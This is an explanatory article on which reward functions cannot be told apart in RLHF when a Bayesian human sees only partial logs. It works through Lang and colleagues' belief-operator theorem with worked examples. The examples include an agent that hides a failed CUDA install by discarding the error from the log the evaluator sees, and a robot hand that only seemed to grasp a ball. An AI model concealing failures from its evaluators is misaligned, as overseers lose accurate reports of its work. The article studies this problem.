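# Reward functions that cannot be told apart when learning from a Bayesian human with partial observations

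## Learning a reward from someone who sees only part of what happened

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for teaching a computer system a goal that nobody has managed to write down. People demonstrate or judge behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function (a rule that scores situations with numbers) that would explain what they did. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two samples of an AI system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and further training moves the system toward behaviour that scores well. The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have used RLHF or a variant of it.

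More than one reward function usually fits a person's choices. This ambiguity is often harmless, but it is less so when the person making the comparisons saw only part of the behaviour, because two quite different goals can then lead to exactly the same judgments, however many comparisons the person makes. Which reward functions cannot be told apart depends on what the person could see and what they expected of the AI beforehand.

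*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent working in a user's terminal has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The human evaluator sees only a log of each command's output, and the agent can add a few characters to the CUDA command to discard any error message. If the log contains only a confirmation that the drivers installed, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and discarded the error. Both runs produce the same log, so the evaluator has to guess which one happened in order to judge it.

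Human evaluators have made this kind of mistake in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, and training on that approval can reward the wrong behaviour.

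The mathematical setting comes from Lang and colleagues. Their main theorems allow the human evaluator to have any belief about the events behind a log. In an appendix, they assume more about the evaluator, who knows how the environment works, starts with probabilities over the policies the AI might be following, and applies Bayes' rule to what the log shows.

### States, trajectories and returns

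The environment is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each time step it is in one of finitely many *states*. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and its sequence of states, $\vec s = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$, is a *trajectory*.

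A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each state. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G(\vec s) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less when $\gamma$ is below 1, and all rewards count equally when it is 1. $R$ stands for what the human values, which the human cannot write down and the learner never sees directly.

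In the installation example $\gamma = 1$ and a trajectory has four states. The start and end states have reward 0, installed drivers 1, a working CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5. Concealing a failure carries an extra penalty. With a penalty of 1, the value in the paper's tabulated experiments, a concealed failure has reward −6. Four of the possible trajectories then look like this:

| What happened | Return | What the log shows |
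|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, CUDA succeeded | 0 + 1 + 10 + 0 = 11 | Two confirmations |
| Drivers installed, agent stopped | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | Driver confirmation only |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed openly | 0 + 1 − 5 + 0 = −4 | Driver confirmation, CUDA error |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed, error discarded | 0 + 1 − 6 + 0 = −5 | Driver confirmation only |

The value of a policy is its expected return, the average of $G$ over trajectories, weighted by each trajectory's probability under the policy. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes this average.

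### What reaches the evaluator

The agent can act on the full state, while the human gets an observation. The *observation kernel* is the table of probabilities $P_O(o \mid s)$, the chance of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. Here is one for a machine with two states and a slightly unreliable status log:

| State | Log shows "ok" | Log shows "error" |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Broken | 0.3 | 0.7 |

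Each row sums to 1 because the log shows one of two things in either state. The columns need not sum to 1, and the "ok" column sums to 1.2. Someone who knows the state can read the probability of each log output from that state's row. An evaluator who sees "ok" has to infer the state, which requires using Bayes' rule to combine the probabilities in the "ok" column with a prior over the states.

Over a whole trajectory the probabilities multiply, since each observation depends only on the state at that moment:

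$$P(\vec o \mid \vec s) = P_O(o_0 \mid s_0) \times P_O(o_1 \mid s_1) \times \cdots \times P_O(o_T \mid s_T)$$

If the machine works at the first step and is broken at the second, the evaluator sees "ok, ok" with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and "ok, error" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The two sequences that start with a false alarm together have the remaining probability of 0.10.

The kernel in the installation example contains only zeros and ones, so each state always produces the same observation. The evaluator still cannot tell some trajectories apart, because a concealed failure and the end state both leave nothing in the log. As a result, two trajectories with returns of 1 and −5 share a log. Full observation is the special case in which every trajectory has a unique observation sequence and the evaluator knows which trajectory each sequence corresponds to.

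Lang and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment. This excludes AI systems that report on their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing.

### From choices back to rewards

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high return under a given reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* works from behaviour to a reward function that explains it. Some people use the second term more broadly than others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, follow the common usage and apply it to learning from an expert's demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, acknowledge that usage but treat demonstrations as one case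 among many. A person who compares two trajectories, pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the robot off is also choosing from a set of options, sometimes an implicit one, roughly in line with what they value.

More recent reviews disagree about whether RLHF counts as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, discuss all training of language models on human preferences as IRL, though their table of problem types gives preference-based learning a separate row. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RLHF as "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense" and splits it into two forward steps, learning a reward and then optimising it. The mathematics doesn't depend on which definition is used. The broad sense, which includes RLHF, is convenient because the first step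 infers returns from the frequencies of the choices they produced. The behaviour here is pairwise comparison, in which a human looks at two episodes and picks one.

To invert choices, the learner needs a rule for how people make them. The usual one is the *Boltzmann choice rule*. The probability that the human prefers $\vec s$ to $\vec s'$ is

$$P(\vec s \succ \vec s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec s) - G(\vec s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

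The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The human is therefore equally likely to pick either of two equally good trajectories, and errs less often as the gap in return widens. The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better one. If the gap is 5, they pick it with probability 0.73 when $\beta = 0.2$ and 0.993 when $\beta = 1$.

Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for the rule, based on a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice probabilities that fit this description, the Boltzmann ones have the greatest entropy, which roughly means that they assume the least beyond it. Real people still don't follow the rule, as Lang and colleagues admit. They call it an optimistic assumption because they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their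 model. When the human sees only a log, Lang and colleagues keep the rule but replace the actual return with the return the human *expects* given the log.

### The benchmark: a human who sees everything

Suppose for now that nothing is hidden. Let the human compare the same two trajectories over and over, and the share of times they pick the first approaches the choice probability $p$. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so the learner can run it backwards:

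$$G(\vec s) - G(\vec s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Take three trajectories from the installation example: success (return 11), stopping after the drivers (1) and open failure (−4). Let $\beta = 0.2$. The learner knows $\beta$ but not the returns, and it collects these frequencies:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first | $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
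| Success over stopping | 0.881 | 2 | 10 |
| Stopping over open failure | 0.731 | 1 | 5 |
| Success over open failure | 0.953 | 3 | 15 |

The third row follows from the other two, because 10 + 5 = 15. To turn differences into returns, the learner sets the return of one trajectory arbitrarily, say open failure at 0. Stopping is then worth 5 and success 15. Each return is 4 too high, and the learner can never find this out, because the choice rule depends only on differences.

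The learner does not need to find out whether its returns are off by a constant, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's return raises the value of every policy equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, if CUDA installs successfully half the time, attempting it openly has an expected return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, against 1 for stopping. The learner values the two policies at 7.5 and 5, both 4 higher, so the gap is still 2.5.

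A function is *identifiable* if unlimited feedback determines it up to an additive constant. Skalse and colleagues showed that the return function is identifiable under full observation, and Lang and colleagues use this result as the benchmark for partial observation.

Even here, the reward function is not identifiable in general. In an environment that always goes from state $a$ to state $b$ and stops, with $\gamma = 0.5$, adding 1 to the reward of $a$ and subtracting 2 from the reward of $b$ changes the return by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so no comparison of trajectories can detect the change. Skalse and colleagues, who attach rewards to moves between states and let episodes run forever, show that all such changes come from *potential shaping*, apart from changes to the rewards for moves that can never occur. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with the same value for all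 starting states, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for a constant at the start. These changes are harmless when choosing a policy in the same environment, because a policy's value depends on rewards only through returns.

The benchmark relies on the human making mistakes. Someone who always picked the better trajectory would reveal only that success is better than stopping, and stopping is better than open failure. Returns of 11, 1 and −4 fit that order, and so do 11, 10 and −4. With even odds of success, attempting CUDA is worth 3.5 in both cases, but stopping is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, so the best policy is to attempt CUDA in the first case and stop in the second. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that Boltzmann noise reveals how much better one trajectory is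 than another, which many other kinds of noise would not.

The benchmark also assumes unlimited data, which matters a good deal when choice probabilities are close to 1. If the human preferred success to open failure with frequency 0.97 in a finite sample, instead of the true 0.953, the learner would infer a reward gap of 17.4 instead of 15. A wrong $\beta$ matters less. A learner that assumed 0.1 when the true value was 0.2 would double every gap but still rank all policies correctly.

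### Linear maps and what they lose

Under full observation, the learner only has to invert the sigmoid. When the human sees only part of what happened, this step gives only the differences between the returns the human *expects* after seeing each log. The learner still has to work out the trajectories' actual returns from those expectations, which is a linear algebra problem.

A return function on finitely many trajectories is a list of numbers, a vector. A *linear map* turns vectors into vectors in such a way that adding two inputs adds their outputs, and multiplying an input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. A *matrix* is a table that specifies such a map: each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the entries of the input, with the weights in one row. Take

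$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix copies the first number and averages the other two. Applied to the returns of success (11), stopping (1) and concealed failure (−5), it gives 11 and −2. An evaluator who recognises success with certainty, but cannot tell stopping from concealed failure and thinks them equally likely, would arrive at the same two numbers.

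The *null space* of a linear map is the set of inputs that the map sends to zero. $M$ sends a vector to zero exactly when the first number is 0 and the other two cancel, so its null space consists of all vectors $(0, t, -t)$. Adding one of these to an input never changes the output. With $t = 2$ the returns become 11, 3 and −7, and with $t = -6$ they become 11, −5 and 1. $M$ still gives 11 and −2 in both cases, even though the second set of returns makes concealing a failure better than stopping.

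The *image* of a map is the set of its possible outputs. The image of $M$ contains every pair $(a, b)$, since the input $(a, b, b)$ produces it. The *rank* is the dimension of the image, which equals the largest number of rows such that none is a combination of the others. The rank of $M$ is 2. Rank and the dimension of the null space add up to the number of columns, here 2 + 1 = 3. Any matrix that maps three numbers to two therefore loses at least one dimension.

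The *return map* $\Gamma$, which turns a reward function on states into a return function on trajectories, is also linear. Its matrix has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state. Each entry is the number of times the trajectory visits the state, with a visit at time $t$ counted as $\gamma^t$. In the installation example, the row for the trajectory that stops after installing the drivers has a 1 for the start, a 1 for installed drivers, a 2 for the end state (which the trajectory occupies twice) and zeros elsewhere. For the environment that goes from $a$ to $b$, the matrix is the single row $(1, 0.5)$. Its null space contains $(1, -2)$, the change in reward that no comparison could detect.

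A return function in the image of $\Gamma$ is *time-separable*, meaning it is the discounted sum of some reward function on states. Many return functions are not time-separable. For example, when $\gamma = 1$, every return function in the image gives the same return to two trajectories that visit the same states in a different order, so the return function of a human who cares about the order is outside the image.

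The papers use "kernel" for two unrelated things. Mathematicians often use it for the null space of a map, which is the set of inputs that the map sends to zero. Lang and colleagues write "ker" for this, but their observation kernel is a table of probabilities. Lang and Forré also use both senses, for the null spaces of their linear maps and for a "transition kernel", which gives the probabilities of the next state. From here on, "kernel" refers only to the observation kernel, and "null space" is the term for the other sense.

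## How the human forms a belief with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator sees a log that contains only a driver confirmation. Before seeing it, they expected the agent to do one of three things with equal probability after installing the drivers: stop, try to install CUDA openly, or try to install it with any error discarded. They also know that CUDA installs successfully half the time. The prior probability that the agent stopped is therefore 1/3, and the prior probability of a concealed failure is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. No other run produces this log, so by Bayes' rule the evaluator believes with probability 2/3 that the agent stopped and with probability 1/3 that it hid a failure. The returns of those two runs are 1 and −5, so the expected return is −1.

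Lang and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a general procedure.

### The joint distribution

The *policy prior* $B(\pi)$ is the human's probability, before observing anything, that the AI follows the policy $\pi$. $B$ stands for belief and denotes all of the human's probabilities.

The human assumes that the AI keeps one policy $\pi$ throughout an episode, which starts in state $s_0$ with probability $P_0(s_0)$. Multiplying the probabilities of the policy, the starting state and every later action, transition and observation gives a joint distribution, in which $\vec a$ is the sequence of actions:

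$$B(\pi, \vec s, \vec a, \vec o) = B(\pi)\, P_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \prod_{t=0}^{T} P_O(o_t \mid s_t)$$

$B(\pi)$ is the only subjective term. The starting probabilities, transition probabilities and observation kernel are the true ones, because this human knows how the environment works. The reward function does not appear in the calculation.

### One update at a time

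Write $s_{0:t}$ for the states up to time $t$ and $o_{0:t}$ for the observations up to then. The human holds a joint belief $B(s_{0:t}, \pi \mid o_{0:t})$ about the states and the policy. Then a new observation $o_{t+1}$ arrives, and Bayes' rule gives

$$B(s_{0:t+1}, \pi \mid o_{0:t+1}) \propto B(s_{0:t+1}, \pi \mid o_{0:t}) \times B(o_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, \pi, o_{0:t})$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the human still has to divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Three independences simplify the right-hand side:

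1. Given the state at that moment, an observation is independent of the policy, the earlier states and the earlier observations. The right factor is therefore just $P_O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$.
2. The left factor is the old belief $B(s_{0:t}, \pi \mid o_{0:t})$ times the probability of the new state given everything in that belief. The human doesn't see the action that led to the new state, and so has to sum over all possible actions. Given the current state and the action, the next state is independent of the policy, the earlier states and the observations so far, which leaves $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$.
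3. Given the policy and the current state, the action is independent of the earlier states and the observations so far. Its probability is $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$.

The result is Proposition C.1 of Lang and colleagues:

$$B(s_{0:t+1}, \pi \mid o_{0:t+1}) \propto B(s_{0:t}, \pi \mid o_{0:t}) \left[ \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right] P_O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

At each step, the human multiplies the old belief by the chance that the policy leads to the new state and by the chance that the new state produces what they saw. The starting belief is $B(\pi)\,P_0(s_0)\,P_O(o_0 \mid s_0)$. After the last observation, the human sums the joint belief over all policies (or integrates, if they form a continuum), which leaves a belief about the trajectory alone, $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$.

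### An example with three states

Lang and colleagues use a small environment with states $a$, $b$ and $c$. From $a$, the agent can move to $b$ or to $c$. From $b$ it always moves to $c$, and it never leaves $c$. An episode is three states long, so the possible trajectories are $abc$, $acc$, $bcc$ and $ccc$. The human recognises $c$ but sees "o" in both $a$ and $b$, so cannot tell them apart.

A single number describes the policy: the probability $\lambda$ of moving from $a$ to $c$. The paper leaves the probabilities open. Let the episode start in $a$, $b$ or $c$ with probability 0.5, 0.2 or 0.3, and let the human think that $\lambda$ is either 0.1 or 0.9, with even odds. If the log reads "occ", the belief develops like this:

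| Start and $\lambda$ | Before the episode | After "o" | After "oc" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.056 |
| $a$, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.500 |
| $b$, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.222 |
| $b$, 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.222 |
| $c$, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$, 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The initial "o" rules out a start in $c$, so the probabilities of the other four rows increase in proportion. The next "c" means an agent in $a$ must have moved straight to $c$, so the human multiplies each $a$ row by its $\lambda$ and each $b$ row by 1, then rescales. The final "c" does not change the belief, because the agent could not have gone anywhere else.

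Adding the rows for each start gives the belief about the trajectory. The human assigns probability 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44, to $bcc$ and 0.56 to $acc$. Adding the rows for each $\lambda$ gives the belief about the policy, and the probability of $\lambda = 0.9$ rises from 0.5 to 0.72. This rise comes entirely from the possibility that the agent started in $a$. If the human learned that the trajectory was $bcc$, the probability would return to 0.5, because the agent would never have faced the choice.

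Each of the other two logs can come from only one trajectory. The log "ooc" can come only from $abc$, and it lowers the probability of $\lambda = 0.9$ to 0.1. The log "ccc" leaves that probability at 0.5.

### What remains of the policy prior

There is a shorter way to the same belief about the trajectory. The *trajectory prior* is the probability of each trajectory after averaging over the policy prior:

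$$B(\vec s) = \sum_\pi B(\pi)\, P^\pi(\vec s)$$

Here $P^\pi(\vec s)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the policy $\pi$. Once the trajectory is given, the policy has no further influence on the observations, so the human can apply Bayes' rule to the whole episode at once:

$$B(\vec s \mid \vec o) = \frac{P(\vec o \mid \vec s)\, B(\vec s)}{\sum_{\vec s'} P(\vec o \mid \vec s')\, B(\vec s')}$$

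The policy prior enters this formula only through the trajectory prior $B(\vec s)$, so two people with different policy priors but the same trajectory prior will have the same belief about any single episode.

In the three-state example, the trajectory prior is 0.25 for $abc$, 0.25 for $acc$, 0.2 for $bcc$ and 0.3 for $ccc$. Each trajectory can produce only one log, so a human who sees "occ" discards the trajectories that do not produce it and rescales the probabilities of the remaining two. Noisy observations would also change the odds between trajectories that fit the log. In a one-step example from the same paper, the human expects two actions equally often, and the observation indicates the right one two times out of three. The human therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the action that the observation indicates.

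Here are three policy priors that all have a mean $\lambda$ of 0.5:

| Policy prior | Belief in $bcc$ after "occ" | Mean of $\lambda$ after "occ" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9, even odds | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

These three people learn different things about the agent from the same log, but they agree completely about what happened in the episode. The trajectory prior depends only on the mean of $\lambda$. The agent makes this choice at most once, so the probability of each trajectory contains $\lambda$, $1 - \lambda$, or neither, and the average of such an expression depends only on the mean.

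This stops being true if the agent can return to $a$ and choose again. The probability of choosing $c$ both times is $\lambda^2$, which averages 0.41 if $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and is 0.25 if $\lambda$ is known to be 0.5. If the human sees the agent choose $c$ once and the next choice is hidden, the two-valued prior leads them to believe that the hidden choice was also $c$ with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Someone certain that $\lambda$ is 0.5 still assigns probability 0.5, because they learn nothing about the policy from the choice they saw. Choices in different states can be linked in the same way, for instance if the human thinks that an agent that hides driver errors would also hide CUDA errors. In all these cases, replacing the policy prior with a single average policy gives the wrong trajectory prior.

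After reading "occ", the human has a belief about the policy and a belief about the trajectory, but only the belief about the trajectory affects how they judge the episode. The *belief-based return* is the return they expect given the log, which is the average of $G(\vec s)$ weighted by $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$. If the reward of $c$ is 0, the belief-based return of "occ" is $0.56\,R(a) + 0.44\,R(b)$. The 0.72 probability that $\lambda = 0.9$ does not appear in this expression because the human is judging how the episode went, not whether the agent is good.

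The human's score for a log depends on their values as well as their beliefs. Let $R(a) = 0$. If two people hold the same belief about what happened, but one gives $b$ a reward of 1 and the other gives it −1, they score the log at 0.44 and −0.44. People with different beliefs can also give the same score. A score of 0.44 could come from a belief of 0.44 in $bcc$ and a reward of 1, or from a belief of 0.88 and a reward of 0.5, so a learner that gets the belief wrong will misread the values.

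### A human who knows the policy

What if the human has no doubt about the policy? All of the policy prior then sits on the policy that the AI really follows, and the trajectory prior is simply $P^\pi(\vec s)$. Lang and colleagues prove, as Proposition D.1, that the human's judgements are then correct on average: the mean belief-based return over many episodes equals the policy's true value. Write $B^\pi$ for the probabilities of a human who knows $\pi$. The proof rearranges a sum:

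$$\sum_{\vec o} B^\pi(\vec o) \sum_{\vec s} B^\pi(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s} P^\pi(\vec s)\, G(\vec s) \sum_{\vec o} P(\vec o \mid \vec s) = \sum_{\vec s} P^\pi(\vec s)\, G(\vec s)$$

The left equality is Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a log times the belief in a trajectory given that log equals the probability of the trajectory times the probability that it produces the log. The right equality holds because the probabilities of all logs for a given trajectory sum to 1.

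For example, let $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and let $b$ have reward 1 and the other states 0. The return is 0.5 for $abc$, 1 for $bcc$ and 0 for the rest, so the policy's value is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.225. The human sees "occ" in 65% of episodes and scores it at 0.2/0.65 = 0.308. They see "ooc" in 5% of episodes and score it at 0.5. Their average score is 0.65 × 0.308 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225, the same as the policy's value. The human overrates every $acc$ episode by 0.308 and underrates every $bcc$ episode by 0.692, but these errors cancel in the average because $acc$ occurs in 45% of episodes and $bcc$ in only 20%.

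The cancellation does not help a learner that wants the return of each trajectory. From the score for "occ", the learner can infer only the weighted average $\tfrac{9}{13} G(acc) + \tfrac{4}{13} G(bcc)$. If the return of $acc$ rises by 4 and that of $bcc$ falls by 9, the score stays the same. The learner therefore cannot separate the two returns unless a further assumption about rewards relates them. Lang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the human knows the policy but observes nothing. This human can still give every episode the policy's expected return and be right on average, but all episodes then get the same score, so the learner cannot learn anything about any trajectory by comparing them.

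The averages are also wrong when the human is unsure of the policy. If the human gives equal probability to $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the average score is 0.314 instead of 0.225 for an agent with $\lambda = 0.9$, and 0.336 instead of 0.425 for an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$. The two errors cancel when averaged over both policies, but the AI follows only one of them, so its average score is still wrong. Lang and colleagues call the case of a known policy unrealistic, and none of their other results depend on it.

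### Whether people reason like this

People don't compute these posteriors explicitly. An environment with ten states and episodes of twenty steps has up to 10²⁰ trajectories. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole sequences of states, and Lang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own paper. Lang and Forré propose that people think in terms of features, such as whether the robot hand grasped the ball.

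People might still reach roughly the right answers with less computation, and there is evidence that they do in simple settings. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed participants a single snapshot of an agent in a small grid and asked which gem it was trying to reach. In another task, participants saw letter blocks left on a table by someone partway through spelling a word, and judged which blocks that person had touched. The researchers compared these answers with those of a Bayesian model that considers possible paths to and from the snapshot and weighs each by how likely a mostly rational agent would be to take it. This weighting resembles a trajectory prior. The judgements of 200 participants correlated strongly with the model's. The model needed only ten sampled paths per goal, where an earlier method had used more than 300,000 on a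 simple grid. Chandra and colleagues think that people may do something similar, but they tested only the answers, not the mental process behind them.

Participants in *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had a harder task. They watched two agents in a simulated household and had to say, as early as possible, which one was responsible for a change, such as a running washing machine. They did better than GPT-4, a language model, and better than a simulation method that used the true dynamics and learned the agents' policies from their past behaviour. So people are good at this kind of inference, but these results don't show that they use Bayes' rule.

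A person may not have one stable policy prior. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people an agent's actions in some states and asked them to predict its actions in others. People can do this by working out what the agent wants and planning on its behalf, or by assuming it will act as it did in similar states, without any notion of a goal. They found that people use different approaches in different contexts, in this case a grid world and a simulator of HIV treatment. The same person may thus expect goal-directed behaviour in one environment and habit in another, so a policy prior that fits them in one may not transfer to the other.

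Evaluators may also be wrong about the environment. If the evaluator in the installation example at the start of this section believes that CUDA always fails, they consider a concealed failure as likely as stopping. Their belief in a concealed failure rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the return they expect falls from −1 to −2, although neither their values nor their expectations about what the agent will attempt have changed. An evaluator who is unsure of the dynamics could put a prior on those too and average over it, but one who is confident and mistaken will have the wrong prior over trajectories.

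Lang and colleagues' main theorem, which describes what the comparisons reveal about returns, allows any fixed belief about the trajectories behind each log, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, the host, Filan, noted that because the paper works with the human's actual belief, whether a policy counts as deceptive can depend on how badly the human reasons. Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, responded with the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The theorem covers even this person, provided that they always draw the same conclusion from the same observations. Bayes' rule adds an account of where the probabilities come from, so one can ask how they change when the log or the policy prior changes.

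The reply does not cover beliefs that shift between episodes. Lang and colleagues assume a human without memory, who starts every episode from the same prior. A consistent Bayesian who knew that the agent's policy stayed the same would carry over what they learned from earlier episodes. In the three-state example, a second "occ" in a row would lower the belief in $bcc$ from 0.44 to 0.37. Beliefs can also shift within a single comparison. If the human sees "occ" next to an "ooc" from the same agent, the "ooc" is evidence of a low $\lambda$, which raises the belief in $bcc$ for the "occ" episode to 0.69. The belief for "occ" then depends on which log appears beside it.

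People sometimes carry beliefs about an AI system from one interaction to the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. This is compatible with Bayes' rule, since someone who sees no connection between two skills should not revise. But when the researchers chose pairs that seemed related, people's beliefs changed in ways that a program could predict from the text of the questions. When mistakes had serious consequences, short interactions left people overconfident about the largest models.

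## Which rewards produce the same comparisons

Someone who compares two logs is really comparing their belief-based returns, each of which is an average over trajectories. The *belief operator*, $\mathbf B$, is the matrix of the weights in these averages. It has a row for each observation sequence, a column for each trajectory, and the entry $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ where they meet. Multiplying it by a return function gives the belief-based returns of all logs at once:

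$$(\mathbf B G)(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s)$$

Take the three-state example again, with even odds on $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. With columns for $abc$, $acc$, $bcc$ and $ccc$, and rows for "ooc", "occ" and "ccc", the belief operator is

$$\mathbf B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac59 & \tfrac49 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is a probability distribution and sums to 1, so if every trajectory has the same return, every log's belief-based return equals that return. The proof below uses this fact.

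The human chooses between logs by the Boltzmann rule, with $\mathbf B G$ in place of $G$:

$$P(\vec o \succ \vec o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf B G)(\vec o) - (\mathbf B G)(\vec o')]\big)$$

Suppose the learner knows $\mathbf B$ and $\beta$, knows which logs the human saw, and has unlimited comparisons of every pair. Even under these generous assumptions, the learner cannot tell some reward functions apart.

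### The proof

Let $R$ be the human's true reward function and $\tilde R$ another reward function, with return functions $G$ and $\tilde G$. Suppose both reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities for every pair of logs.

1. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities mean equal gaps. For any two logs, the gap between their belief-based returns is the same under $\tilde G$ as under $G$.
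2. Let $D(\vec o)$ be the amount by which the belief-based return of $\vec o$ is higher under $\tilde G$ than under $G$. Equal gaps mean that $D(\vec o) = D(\vec o')$ for every pair of logs, so $D$ is the same number $c'$ for all of them.
3. Because $\mathbf B$ is linear, $\mathbf B(\tilde G - G)$ equals $c'$ in every entry. $\mathbf B$ also turns the constant return function $c'$ into $c'$, so $\mathbf B(\tilde G - G - c') = 0$. The function $G' = \tilde G - G - c'$ is therefore in the null space of $\mathbf B$.
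4. $G'$ is time-separable too. A constant return of $c'$ comes from giving every state the reward $c = c'(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^{T+1})$, or $c'/(T+1)$ when $\gamma = 1$. Hence $G' = \Gamma(\tilde R - R - c)$.

Conversely, if $\tilde G = G + G' + c'$ and $\mathbf B G' = 0$, then $\mathbf B \tilde G = \mathbf B G + c'$, and the constant cancels whenever the human compares two logs.

This is Theorem C.2 of Lang and colleagues. A reward function is feedback-compatible, meaning that it would produce exactly the comparisons the human gives, if and only if its return function has the form

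$$\tilde G = G + G' + c'$$

where $c'$ is a constant and $G'$ lies both in the null space of $\mathbf B$ and in the image of $\Gamma$. The set of all such $G'$ is the *ambiguity*. Equivalently, $\tilde R = R + R' + c$, where $R'$ is a reward function with $\mathbf B \Gamma R' = 0$.

The proof uses only that the rows of $\mathbf B$ sum to 1 and that the choice rule turns different gaps into different probabilities. Any strictly increasing function could replace the sigmoid, as long as the learner knew which one.

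A learner can identify the reward function as precisely as the theorem allows. Lang and colleagues take the usual loss function of RLHF, which penalises a reward model for predicting the human's choices badly, and build $\mathbf B$ into the predictions. If the data are unlimited and include every log, and the model can represent any reward function, the loss is lowest at exactly the feedback-compatible reward functions. The human's choices do not affect which of these the learner ends up with. If the learner stores one reward per state and uses plain gradient descent, it never moves in a direction that leaves its predictions unchanged, so that part of the reward keeps its initial value.

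### Same expectations, same choices

Several sets appear in this result, and they are easy to confuse:

| Set | What it contains | Effect of adding a member to the true function |
|---|---|---|
| Null space of $\mathbf B$ | Return functions of any kind | Same belief-based returns, though perhaps no reward function has the resulting returns |
| Null space of $\mathbf B\Gamma$ | Reward functions | Same belief-based returns |
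| Ambiguity | Time-separable return functions | Same belief-based returns |
| Null space of $\mathbf B\Gamma$, plus constants | Reward functions | All belief-based returns shift equally, so same choices |
| Ambiguity, plus constants | Time-separable return functions | All belief-based returns shift equally, so same choices |

Requiring two reward functions to give the human the same expectations is stricter than requiring them to produce the same comparisons. For example, if the human thought every log was worth 3 more, their comparisons would stay the same.

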